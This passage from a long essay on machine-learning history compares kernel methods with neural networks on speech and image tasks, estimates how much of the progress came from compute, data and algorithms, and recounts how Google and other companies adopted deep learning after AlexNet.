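where y lists the labels of the training examples, k(x, X) lists the similarity of x to each example, and K, the kernel matrix, is the table of similarities between all pairs of them. I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ discourages the machine from memorising the labels. An exact solution takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of examples.

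For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, the kernel matrix K has 1.44 trillion entries, which fill about 5.8 terabytes at four bytes each. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet had 6 gigabytes of memory between them. The number of operations was less of an obstacle. A standard exact solution takes about n³/3 operations, or 6 × 10¹⁷ for n = 1.2 million, and a rough count from AlexNet's layer sizes gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ for its 90 passes through the data. But with ten times as many images, K would be 100 times larger and the exact solution would take 1,000 times as many operations, while each pass of network training would take only ten times as many.

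The linear SVMs that led ImageNet before AlexNet did not need this table. Training them takes a fixed amount of computation per example, as it does for a network, so they could learn from every training image. They still lost by ten points in 2012. The computation required doesn't explain their defeat on its own, although it may have stopped researchers from trying kernels with too many features to write out.

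### Random features

Rahimi and Recht found a way to approximate many such kernels in 2007. May, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2017), in *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition*, give the formula

k(x, x′) ≈ (1/D) Σ √2 cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ) × √2 cos(ωᵢ·x′ + bᵢ)

The program draws D random pairs (ωᵢ, bᵢ) once and uses them for every example. For the Gaussian kernel, it draws ωᵢ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ and bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2π.

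The points 1.5 and 2 have a Gaussian similarity of 0.88 when σ is 1. The product of the two cosine terms is 1.01 if ω is 0.8 and b is 1, and −0.19 if ω is −1.5 and b is 4. Single draws of ω and b give very inaccurate estimates, but the average of 10,000 draws is typically within 0.01 of the true similarity.

Each example thus becomes a list of D numbers, and a linear model can learn from these lists without comparing pairs of examples. The result is equivalent to a neural network with one hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the last layer.

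### Large kernels on speech

Speech recognition was a good place to try this, because a kernel machine could replace the neural network in a recogniser without changing anything else. In 2014, Huang and colleagues tested random features on TIMIT, a small set of recorded sentences. In *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods* (2014), Lu, May and colleagues used telephone conversations in Bengali and Cantonese, with more than seven million slices of training audio in each language. Their best kernel machines used up to 200,000 random features and came close to their best neural networks, with an error of 70.0% against 69.5% on Bengali and 65.7% against 66.3% on Cantonese. The errors were high because the recordings were noisy and only about 20 hours were available for training.

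The kernel machines didn't take especially long to train. One with 25,000 features took less than five hours on a single graphics processor. A competitive network took about the same time, plus 12 hours of pretraining, and had many more settings to choose.

However, *A Comparison Between Deep Neural Nets and Kernel Acoustic Models* found in 2016 that kernels could match networks at labelling single slices of sound and still produce significantly worse transcripts. *A Comparison Between Deep Neural Nets and Kernel Acoustic Models* suggests that this was because networks gave more confident probabilities. May and colleagues therefore decided when to stop training with a measure that rewards confidence, which helped both methods. They also reduced the number of weights in the last layer and selected the most useful random features. With 100,000 features, or 200,000 on TIMIT, they got these errors:

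| Task | Training slices | Network | Kernel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT (phones) | 2.3 million | 20.5% | 20.4% |
| English broadcast news (words) | 16 million | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Bengali (words) | 7.7 million | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| Cantonese (characters) | 7.5 million | 63.7% | 63.2% |

These additions helped the kernels more than the networks. On a separate set of Bengali recordings, they lowered the best error from 72.6% to 70.3% for kernels and from 71.1% to 70.2% for networks.

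Selecting features also means the kernel is not entirely fixed, because the training data influences which features are kept. The program trained briefly on a pool of random features, kept those with the largest weights, replaced the rest with new ones, and did this 50 times. Selection lowered the best kernel's error by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on the four tasks.

These results make it plausible that kernel methods could have kept up with the first generation of speech networks if anyone had worked on them as hard in 2010. However, the comparison somewhat favours kernels. Except on TIMIT, IBM had already adapted the input features to each speaker, which left less for a network to learn. The networks were also plain, with four hidden layers, and by 2017 speech groups had moved on to more elaborate designs.

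Matching a plain network meant much less on photographs. Lu and colleagues used four million random features on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and got an error of 42.2%, slightly better than the 43.3% of their best plain network. They left out convolutional networks, which they acknowledged could do significantly better, because those networks build in knowledge about images. Hinton's group had restricted its MNIST comparison similarly in 2006, but vision researchers in 2012 were comparing kernels with convolutional networks.

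### Kernels made from neural networks

A kernel can build in the same knowledge about images if researchers derive it from a convolutional network. One way is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues described in 2018. For a network with weights w and output f, it is

k(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ) (∂f(x′)/∂wⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the weights. This kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another.

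The earlier backpropagation example, a chain with one hidden unit, had weights of 0.5 and 3. For an input of 2, the slopes of its output with respect to the two weights are 6 and 1. For an input of 1, they are 3 and 0.5. The kernel value for this pair of inputs is 6 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 18.5. Training on the input 2, with an error slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, should lower the output for the input 1 by 0.01 × 2 × 18.5 = 0.37. The actual output falls from 1.50 to 1.13, which matches this prediction to two decimal places.

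The step also changes the weights, so the kernel value falls from 18.5 to about 18.0. In a very wide network, with suitable scaling, each weight has to move so little that the kernel hardly changes at all. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a sufficiently wide network trained in this way gives almost the same predictions as kernel regression with its tangent kernel. They then computed the kernels of infinitely wide convolutional networks exactly and compared them with ordinary networks of the same design on CIFAR-10:

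| Layers | Network's error | Kernel's error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.2% | 29.5% |
| 4 | 19.1% | 24.1% |
| 6 | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| 11 | 17.1% | 22.6% |
| 21 | 16.7% | 22.9% |

The kernel did better than the networks when both had three layers, but adding a fourth layer improved the networks far more. Arora's group had left out common aids such as altered training images, so these networks performed well below the best of the time.

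In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020) built kernels from simpler operations that correspond to convolution, averaging and rectified units. The kernel with the same design as their best network had an error of 10%, a large improvement on earlier kernels, but the network had an error of only 4%.

Training on much more data did not remove the difference either. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) used many machines to handle up to five million examples, with a kernel matrix of about 100 terabytes. When they expanded the CIFAR-10 training set 20-fold with altered copies of its images, the error fell to 8.8%, the lowest for a pure kernel method at the time.

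Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found realistic cases where networks also improve faster with data than their tangent kernels do. The error of each method falls roughly as n^(−α), where n is the number of examples. In these cases α was larger for the networks, so extra data widens their relative lead. If α were 0.3 for a network and 0.2 for its kernel, 100 times more data would divide the network's error by about 4 and the kernel's by about 2.5.

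These kernels also required an enormous amount of computation. Adlam and colleagues report that computing a Gaussian kernel for all of CIFAR-10 takes less than a minute on one graphics processor and gives an error of around 40%. A good convolutional kernel gives an error of around 10% but takes about 300 hours, because it compares every position in one picture with every position in the other. ImageNet's training set has 20 times as many images as all of CIFAR-10, and so 400 times as many pairs. At AlexNet's resolution each picture has 49 times as many pixels, which multiplies the computation for each pair by about 2,400. By this estimate, the table for ImageNet would take nearly 300 million processor-hours, roughly a million times as long as AlexNet's training took on much older cards.

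Approximations have not solved this problem. Adlam's group tried four on 1.6 million generated pictures, and all were clearly less accurate than the full calculation. The group still thought ImageNet was "not far from reach", but listed its resolution and 1,000 categories as remaining difficulties.

### Finding the inputs that matter

Vyas and colleagues found that the tangent kernel of a real network kept changing through most of its training, which a fixed kernel cannot do. This can give the network an advantage, which is easiest to see with a simple function.

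Suppose each example has 1,000 inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and that the label is the product of two of them. The learner doesn't know which two. There are 499,500 possible pairs, and the products of any two different pairs are uncorrelated. A kernel machine with n training examples predicts with a weighted sum of n similarity functions, one for each example, and researchers fix these functions before the machine sees any labels. A sum of n functions can't fit many more than n uncorrelated targets well. Averaged over the possible pairs, the share of the variation in the labels that it can explain is therefore at most

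n / 499,500

With 5,000 examples, the limit is 1% of the variation, and explaining half would take about 250,000 examples. This holds for every fixed kernel, however much compute it uses.

The examples themselves contain enough information to find the answer much sooner. With 40 examples, a program that tried every pair would almost certainly find that only the right one matched all the labels. A neural network can represent the function with just two rectified units, since for inputs of +1 and −1,

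x₁x₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − 1

Gradient descent needs many more than 40 examples to find which inputs these units should use. But theorists have shown that it can succeed with a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of inputs, rather than to its square. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) also cites proofs that kernel methods can need more examples than networks that learn features.

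This argument shows that more compute can't always make up for a fixed kernel. Someone who already knew which two inputs mattered could build a kernel from them and learn the function at once, which is also why hand-designed features could help kernel methods so much. But photographs are not random strings of +1 and −1, so the argument does not show how much of AlexNet's lead came from learning features.

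### Kernels that learn features

In 2024 Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the recursive feature machine, which adjusts its kernel to the data. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Fit a kernel machine in the usual way.
2. At each training example, calculate the slope of the prediction with respect to every input, which gives a list of slopes g.
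3. Average the products of these slopes over all the examples, which gives a matrix A = (1/n) Σ g gᵀ. It shows which inputs, or combinations of inputs, affect the prediction most.
4. Set M to a power of A, commonly its square root, and measure the squared distance between two examples as (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′). Then fit the machine again and repeat.

For example, suppose a model has two inputs, and its slopes at its two training examples are (2, 0.1) and (−2, 0.1). The matrix A has 4 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its square root has 2 and 0.1 on the diagonal. A difference of 1 in the first input now adds 2 to the squared distance, while the same difference in the second adds only 0.1, so the learned kernel depends mostly on the first input.

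*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) analyses functions that depend on only a few directions in the data. The first kernel fit mainly captures the simplest part of such a function, but the slopes of that fit can already reveal all the relevant directions, and the next fit gives those directions more weight. The product of two hidden inputs may be hard for this method because it has no simpler part for the first fit to find.

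*xRFM* (2025) adapts the method to tables, where it is useful to identify the columns that matter. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies it for mathematical tasks with corrupted data, to narrow its remaining gap with neural networks. In its basic form, the method learns one linear transformation of the inputs and then applies a standard kernel. This feature learning is much more limited than AlexNet's, in which each layer builds on features that the previous layer learned.

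### What more compute could have changed

The speech experiments suggest that kernel methods fell behind partly because researchers neglected them. Random features dated from 2007, and the 2014 experiments did not depend on any discovery made after 2012. A large speech company could probably have built a kernel recogniser about as good as its first neural one.

Extra compute would almost certainly not have been enough for kernel methods to keep up with deep learning on photographs. Gaussian kernels were feasible to compute but inaccurate, and the much better kernels of 2019 and 2020 took their design from convolutional networks. Even with that design and far more powerful computers than those of 2012, the newer kernels were still less accurate than convolutional networks.

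It is harder to say what would have happened if researchers had put as much effort into kernels that learn features as into neural networks. The recursive feature machine uses only kernel regression and gradients, both available long before 2012, so somebody could have invented it earlier. Showing that this would have mattered would require a feature-learning kernel that matches a good neural network on a task like ImageNet with similar compute. If the kernel needed many layers of learned features to do so, it would be hard to distinguish from a neural network.

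## How much came from compute, data and new techniques

Neural networks needed more compute to beat kernel methods on photographs, and kernel methods would probably still have lost if they had been given more compute too. AlexNet was mainly a much larger version of LeCun's 1998 network, so one way to judge how much compute mattered is to work out how early somebody could have afforded to train AlexNet.

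### When AlexNet became affordable

AlexNet needs about 1.45 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. Learning from the picture takes about three times as many, because carrying the error signal back takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward calculation. Training on 1.2 million pictures, with 90 passes through them, therefore takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses the same figure.

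Dividing this total by a chip's speed gives the training time. Each maximum speed below is the chip's clock rate multiplied by its operations per cycle. Real programs reach only part of the maximum, so the last column is based on 30% of it, a share that Erdil and Besiroglu often use when they don't know the true one.

| Hardware | Maximum speed (billion operations per second) | Time to train AlexNet |
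|---|---|---|
| 400 MHz Pentium II processor, 1998 | 0.4 | 124 years |
| 2.4 GHz dual-core Core 2 processor, 2006 | 38 | 16 months |
| GeForce 8800 GTX graphics card, late 2006 | 346 | 52 days |
| Two GTX 580 graphics cards, used for AlexNet | 3,160 | 6 days |

The estimate for the two GTX 580s matches the five to six days that training took. Understanding AI writes that these cards trained the network "hundreds of times faster" than an ordinary processor, which looks too high for well-written programs. By the figures above, one card was about 40 times faster than the 2006 processor, the same ratio Cireşan's group measured with an earlier card.

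The main change between 1998 and 2012 was that a graduate student could afford the experiment. Nvidia launched the GTX 580 at $499, so the two cards cost about $1,000. The fastest supercomputer of early 1998, ASCI Red, could in principle have done the same work in about two weeks, but it cost tens of millions of dollars, and dividing the training among its thousands of processors would have been very difficult.

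Slow training was also a bigger obstacle than the length of a single run suggests, because researchers rarely get a design right the first time. A group can train about sixty versions in a year if each run takes six days, but in 2006 a run would have taken 16 months, so a group could not have finished even one in a year.

In 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its graphics cards for other kinds of calculation. The first suitable cards had less than a gigabyte of memory, and ImageNet did not appear until 2009. A small laboratory could probably have first produced AlexNet's result between 2007 and 2010, so AlexNet came only two to five years after it became feasible.

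Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in a 2020 essay that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. She called this the hardware lottery. The history of CUDA fits her argument. According to Understanding AI, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had in mind uses for CUDA such as weather simulation and oil exploration, not neural networks. Downloads of CUDA fell for three years after 2009. Hinton asked Nvidia for a free card just after telling a thousand researchers to buy them, and the company refused. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, also wrote that the available tools had greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

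Software mattered too. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) attributes the slow acceptance of AlexNet's approach partly to a lack of efficient tools, and estimates that what took months of programming in 2012 now takes a dozen lines of code.

Hooker's argument seems better at explaining when neural networks won than why they beat kernel methods. Kernel machines also spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and they ran fast on graphics processors in the speech experiments of 2014, so the hardware suited both methods.

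### A 1989 network with later techniques

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun's group had used to read handwritten digits in 1989. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training originally took three days on a workstation, but only 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. Training AlexNet at that workstation's speed would have taken about 60,000 years.

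The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used shrunken MNIST digits. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the 1989 paper. He then added later techniques one after another without adding any images:

| Technique added | Passes through the data | Digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 |
| Error function designed for choosing among categories | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a training rule that adapts the step size for each weight | 23 | 72 |
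| Shifting the training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 |

Together the techniques removed about 60% of the mistakes while using less than four times as much compute. Rectified units made little difference on their own, although Krizhevsky's group considered them essential for AlexNet. They may matter less in a small network, where the error signal has fewer layers to pass through. Karpathy also tried a miniature Vision Transformer, a much newer type of network. With about the same number of weights and operations, it did worse than the 1989 design.

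When Karpathy instead kept the old techniques and used 50,000 training images, the network misread 54 digits. With both the new techniques and the extra images, it misread 24. Training on the larger dataset also took about 30 times as many steps, so this test doesn't separate the effect of data from that of compute, although he found that extra passes through the original images did not help much.

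Krizhevsky and colleagues tested AlexNet by removing or simplifying parts of it. Halving the number of filters in its convolutional layers, so that the network fitted on one graphics card, raised the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Leaving out a step that balanced the outputs of neighbouring filters also raised it by 1.2 points, and using a simpler way of summarising neighbouring outputs raised it by 0.3. These effects add up to less than three points of AlexNet's ten-point lead. The tests do not show how much of the rest came from compute and data, because every version still had most of the techniques, a million labelled photographs and a fast graphics card.

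Looking back in 2017, Malik gave much of the credit to large labelled datasets and graphics processors, alongside innovations such as rectified units. He thought earlier collections of photographs, including PASCAL VOC, were too small for networks with millions of weights. That year, Chen Sun and colleagues at Google used 300 million images to test whether still more data would help. They found that performance on vision tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images. Networks could therefore keep benefiting from data well beyond the scale of ImageNet, but each further gain of about the same size required ten times as many images.

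### Why the shares are not unique

In Karpathy's results, the credit due to new techniques depends on whether they are counted before or after the extra images. Together, the two removed 58 mistakes. If the techniques come first, they account for 50 of these (86%) and the images for 8. If the images come first, they account for 28 and the techniques for 30 (52%).

Here the two causes partly substituted for each other, since shifting images and adding new ones both reduce memorisation. The same problem arises when causes reinforce each other. If a laboratory gets three times as much compute and a better algorithm makes each operation twice as useful, its effective compute rises from 1 to 6, a gain of 5.

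- If the compute comes first, it adds 2 and the algorithm adds 3, so compute gets 40% of the credit.
- If the algorithm comes first, it adds 1 and the compute adds 4, so compute gets 80%.

On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for log 3 / log 6, or 61%, of the sixfold gain, whichever factor is counted first. But measuring gains proportionally is a choice, and benchmark accuracy may not follow the logarithm of effective compute. The share is also independent of order only if the algorithm doubles the value of an operation at every scale.

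Economists have a standard compromise, the Shapley value, which averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. In Karpathy's experiment it gives the techniques (50 + 30) / 2 = 40 of the 58 mistakes, or 69%, and the extra images 31%. This is a fair split of the credit, but it doesn't show what would have happened without one of the causes.

Erdil and Besiroglu applied it to image recognition after 2012. They collected results on ImageNet from more than a hundred vision models and fitted a formula for accuracy:

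accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ is the sigmoid. C rises with the logarithm of training compute and with the year of publication, and D rises with the logarithm of the number of training images and with the year. The year's effect represents better algorithms. Because the two factors multiply, plenty of compute cannot make up for a severe shortage of images.

They used the formula to divide the improvement between pairs of models:

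| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | None |
| AlexNet | ViT-e, a very large Vision Transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101, a later relative of ResNet | BiT-L, trained on far more images | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms mattered most in the first years after AlexNet, when everyone was training on the same 1.28 million images. Compute and data mattered more later. Overall, the study found algorithms and compute about equally important. It estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Their effect on the number of images a model needed was too small to distinguish from zero.

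These shares describe how neural networks improved after they had overtaken other methods. All the comparisons start from AlexNet or a later network, so none of them measures how much of AlexNet's lead over Fisher vectors came from its algorithm.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Another approach holds accuracy constant instead of estimating each factor's share. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained AlexNet and many of its successors on ImageNet, mostly using existing open-source programs. They counted the training operations each network needed to match the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their copy of AlexNet.

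| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 times | 2 times | 44 times |

The compute needed to train a network to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. GoogLeNet, for example, used about 2.6 times as much compute per pass as AlexNet but needed so many fewer passes that it used less in total. Over the same seven years, chips improving at the rate of Moore's law, doubling every two years, would have become 11 times more efficient. Hernandez and Brown attribute the reduction in compute mainly to a handful of ideas, including residual connections, sparser connections between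 filters, and batch normalisation, which keeps each layer's outputs in a steady range during training.

The exact figure depends on fairly arbitrary details. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the reduction would have been 30-fold. Lowering the step size gradually during training, instead of in sudden drops, often changed the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four.

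The choice of target accuracy matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed for 60% accuracy (counting only the first guess) halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved in less than a month. A demanding target makes algorithms look responsible for nearly all the progress, because an old design may need almost unlimited compute to reach an accuracy that a new one reaches easily. Algorithms look less important when the target is easy enough for an old design to reach with a moderately bigger computer.

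Hernandez and Brown thought their number probably understated algorithmic progress, because the measurement starts only once a system has reached the target and so leaves out whatever made AlexNet's accuracy possible. They found faster progress in translation, where the Transformer, a 2017 design that uses attention instead of recurrent layers, matched Sutskever's 2014 network with 61 times less compute.

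### Gains that grow with scale

Saying that "algorithms became 44 times more efficient" suggests that a laboratory with a small computer gains as much as one with a large computer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this for language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. It started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

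They first took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components with older ones, such as earlier training rules and activation functions, measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate effects, including the switch from LSTM networks to Transformers, gave an expected efficiency gain of 21.7 times, but the whole modern network was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Here again the causes overlap, so multiplying their effects overstates the total gain by a factor of almost three.

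To explain the missing gains, the group trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

For example, suppose two methods start with the same avoidable error at the same compute, but halving that error takes 100 times as much compute with the old method and only 30 times as much with the new one. After one halving, the old method needs 100 / 30 = 3.3 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same error. After two halvings it needs 11 times as much, and after three, 37 times. Anyone who tracks the best models over the years will see what looks like steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody has improved either method.

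When Gundlach's group extended their curves to the compute of a large 2023 model, they estimated these gains over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

Measured logarithmically, the first two changes, whose value depends on scale, account for 88% of the total. However, the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the group extrapolated from it to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations. A small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the result. Researchers have also put far more effort into learning how to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might do less badly.

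*Algorithmic progress in language models* had reached the opposite view about scale. It treated changes in the slope as negligible, because a statistical model in which algorithms improved only by changing the slope predicted published results about as well as one with no algorithmic progress. Controlled experiments seem more reliable on this point, since newer published models usually have both better algorithms and more compute, and the two effects are hard to separate. But the experiments are small, and the question remains open.

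If Gundlach's group is right, there may still be two reasons for the pattern. Large-scale methods may simply be where the improvements are, or researchers may have looked for them there because compute was growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but raises this second possibility. It gives an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Improving A to 1,000 changes nothing, while raising T to 100 gives 100 × 100 = 10,000. In such a world, researchers with small computers would have little reason to invent the algorithms that large computers need.

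The evidence from Gundlach's group concerns language models, but something similar probably happened in vision. Karpathy's miniature Vision Transformer performed worse than a 1989 design, although large Vision Transformers outperformed AlexNet by a wide margin. A vision researcher who compared neural networks with SVMs on a few thousand pictures in 2005 could have correctly concluded that the networks were no better at that scale, but wrongly expected the same result with a million pictures.

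### Go with the methods of 2006

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and reward), is the best-known advocate of compute as the main cause of progress. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that can use more compute, chiefly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

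The record in those fields mostly supports Sutton, since learned features and evaluations replaced hand-made ones. But convolutional networks have some human knowledge of pictures built in, and a network without it could not have matched AlexNet by training on the same ImageNet pictures, even with all the compute available in 2012. Sutton's claim is also little help in predicting which general method will win, since SVMs were a general learning method too.

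Yudkowsky puts more weight on ideas. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thinks many inventions came from discovering a "secret sauce" rather than from making an earlier version larger. His example is the Wright brothers, who did not succeed by building a larger version of a failed aeroplane, with four times the wingspan.

In 2021 he used this view to challenge people who think algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed modestly and steadily. If they were right, he argued, somebody should be able to get a computer to play Go at a professional level with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. A reduction of that size over ten years means that the compute required halves about every three years. If it halved every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown estimated, the reduction over ten years would be about 180-fold.

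Hernandez and Brown had already conceded much of his point. They wrote that scaling up a 2013 program for playing video games until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, and that efficiency may improve fastest before anyone has reached a given capability. Defenders of the slower rates can reply that those rates measure how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. That is a reasonable use of them, but rates used this way don't show how much compute an older method would need to do something new.

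The answer to the challenge also depends on what counts as a method of 2006. Even with 16 times AlphaGo's compute, the best Go programs of that year would almost certainly have lost to professionals, since their successors in 2013 still needed a four-stone handicap to beat one. But convolutional networks, Monte Carlo tree search and learning from self-play all existed by the end of 2006. A team that combined them with the benefit of hindsight might get much closer to beating professionals, especially if it could also use better starting weights and rectified units.

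Nobody appears to have run either version of the experiment. Training AlphaGo's first policy network alone took about 1,050 days of GPU time, nearly a hundred times as much as AlexNet, so a researcher who had thought of the combination in 2006 could not have tested it.

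## How long companies and researchers took to switch

After a neural network won on a field's benchmark, companies and research groups still had to decide whether to change their methods. The largest internet companies decided quickly and competed for the few people who knew how to train deep networks, but they switched different products at different times. Google had a neural speech recogniser on phones in 2012 but did not report giving a learned system a major part in its search ranking until 2015.

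### Buying the outsiders

Google had started working on deep learning before AlexNet. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) dates its research group, Google Brain, to 2011, while Parloff gives 2010. In June 2012 the group published an experiment that used 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube and a network spread over 1,000 computers. After the network was shown the images, one unit in its top layer responded strongly to cats. Hinton had also worked at Google under the engineer Jeff Dean. *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025) calls him a "64-year-old intern".

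The ImageNet result that autumn started a bidding war. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reconstructed it from interviews and documents in *Ego, fear and money*. Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever $12 million to join it. Hinton declined, consulted lawyers and decided to hold an auction for the three of them. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a London start-up about two years old. DeepMind soon dropped out. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, returned at $37 million and left again. Baidu and Google were still bidding at $44 million when Hinton and his students stopped the auction because they wanted to work for Google.

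The sale became public on 12 March 2013, five months after Krizhevsky had presented AlexNet in Florence. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) said that Google had bought the company, incorporated the year before, for its research on neural networks, but did not give the price. The students moved to Google, and Hinton divided his time between Google and the university. Google paid $44 million, or almost $15 million per person, and somebody would have paid more, since the bids were still rising. Google also attracted Hinton with the scale of its computing. According to MIT Technology Review, it asked him whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

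Other companies followed within about a year. Baidu opened an institute for deep learning in 2013 and later hired Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain. Facebook announced in December 2013 that LeCun would head its new research centre, as Marginally Interesting (2014) reported. It made the announcement at NIPS. The deep-learning group had held its own unofficial meeting outside that conference in 2007.

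Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Metz and colleagues put its offer at $650 million and report that Facebook offered the founders more. The founders required that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any artificial general intelligence they built. Facebook refused these conditions.

The companies hired from a small pool of researchers. The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* traces Hinton, LeCun, Ng and Nando de Freitas, who went to DeepMind, to a single research programme funded by the Canadian institute CIFAR. By 2015 companies were hiring and buying well beyond this group. The Economist's *Million-Dollar Babies* cites an estimate that large technology companies spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals that year.

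Use of deep learning inside the companies also grew fast. A Google spokesperson told Parloff that the company had two deep learning projects in 2012 and more than 1,000 in 2016. The number therefore doubled about every five months on average, although nobody defined what counted as a project, and some may have been small trials.

### Google Search

Google's search engine ranked web pages by combining hundreds of signals, such as how well a page's text matched the query and how many other pages linked to it. Edmond Lau, a former Google engineer, wrote on Quora in 2011 that Amit Singhal, the head of the ranking team, preferred to tune this system by hand. As Lau understood it, Singhal objected to machine learning because it was hard to tell why a learned system ranked one page above another, and hard to correct the system directly when it was wrong.

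By switching to a neural network, the engineers stood to lose a simple way to trace and correct a bad ranking. Suppose a formula gives text match a weight of 2 and links a weight of 1. Page A scores 0.5 for text and 0.9 for links, a total of 1.9, and page B scores 0.8 and 0.1, a total of 1.7. If A's owner turns out to have paid for the links, an engineer can see that links put A ahead and halve their weight, which lowers A to 1.45 and B to 1.65. In a neural network, thousands of weights may contribute to A's position, and changing them to fix this query will alter the results of other queries in ways that are hard to predict.

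The existing search system also worked well and brought in most of Google's customers, so a bad change could be very expensive. Gains from a new method were harder to demonstrate in search than in speech recognition. A speech group could count wrong words against a correct transcript before and after it changed its model, but people often disagree about which of two pages better answers a query.

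In October 2015 Google disclosed that it was using RankBrain, a learned system that connects unfamiliar words and phrases with ones it already handles. Search Engine Land's *FAQ* quotes a Bloomberg report that within a few months RankBrain had become the third most important of the hundreds of signals Google uses to rank pages. Google also asked its search engineers to look at pages and guess which its search engine would rank first. The engineers were right 70% of the time, and RankBrain was right 80% of the time. These figures are weaker evidence for RankBrain than they seem, because they measure how well it predicted Google's ranking, not whether users got better results.

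Singhal left in February 2016, and John Giannandrea, who had run Google's work on machine intelligence, took over search. Journalists saw this as a sign that the company had changed its mind. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* reports that RankBrain was by then handling a "very large fraction" of new queries, so Google had adopted the new method while Singhal was still in charge. Google had added RankBrain as one more signal, which let the engineers keep the rest of their system. Greg Corrado, a Google researcher, warned that machine learning "isn't just a magic syrup that you pour onto a problem".

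Lau's account is second-hand, and other engineers may have had other reasons. But a lack of money, computers or expertise can't explain the delay, because Google had more of all three than almost any other company and had already changed its speech recogniser.

### Were any companies displaced?

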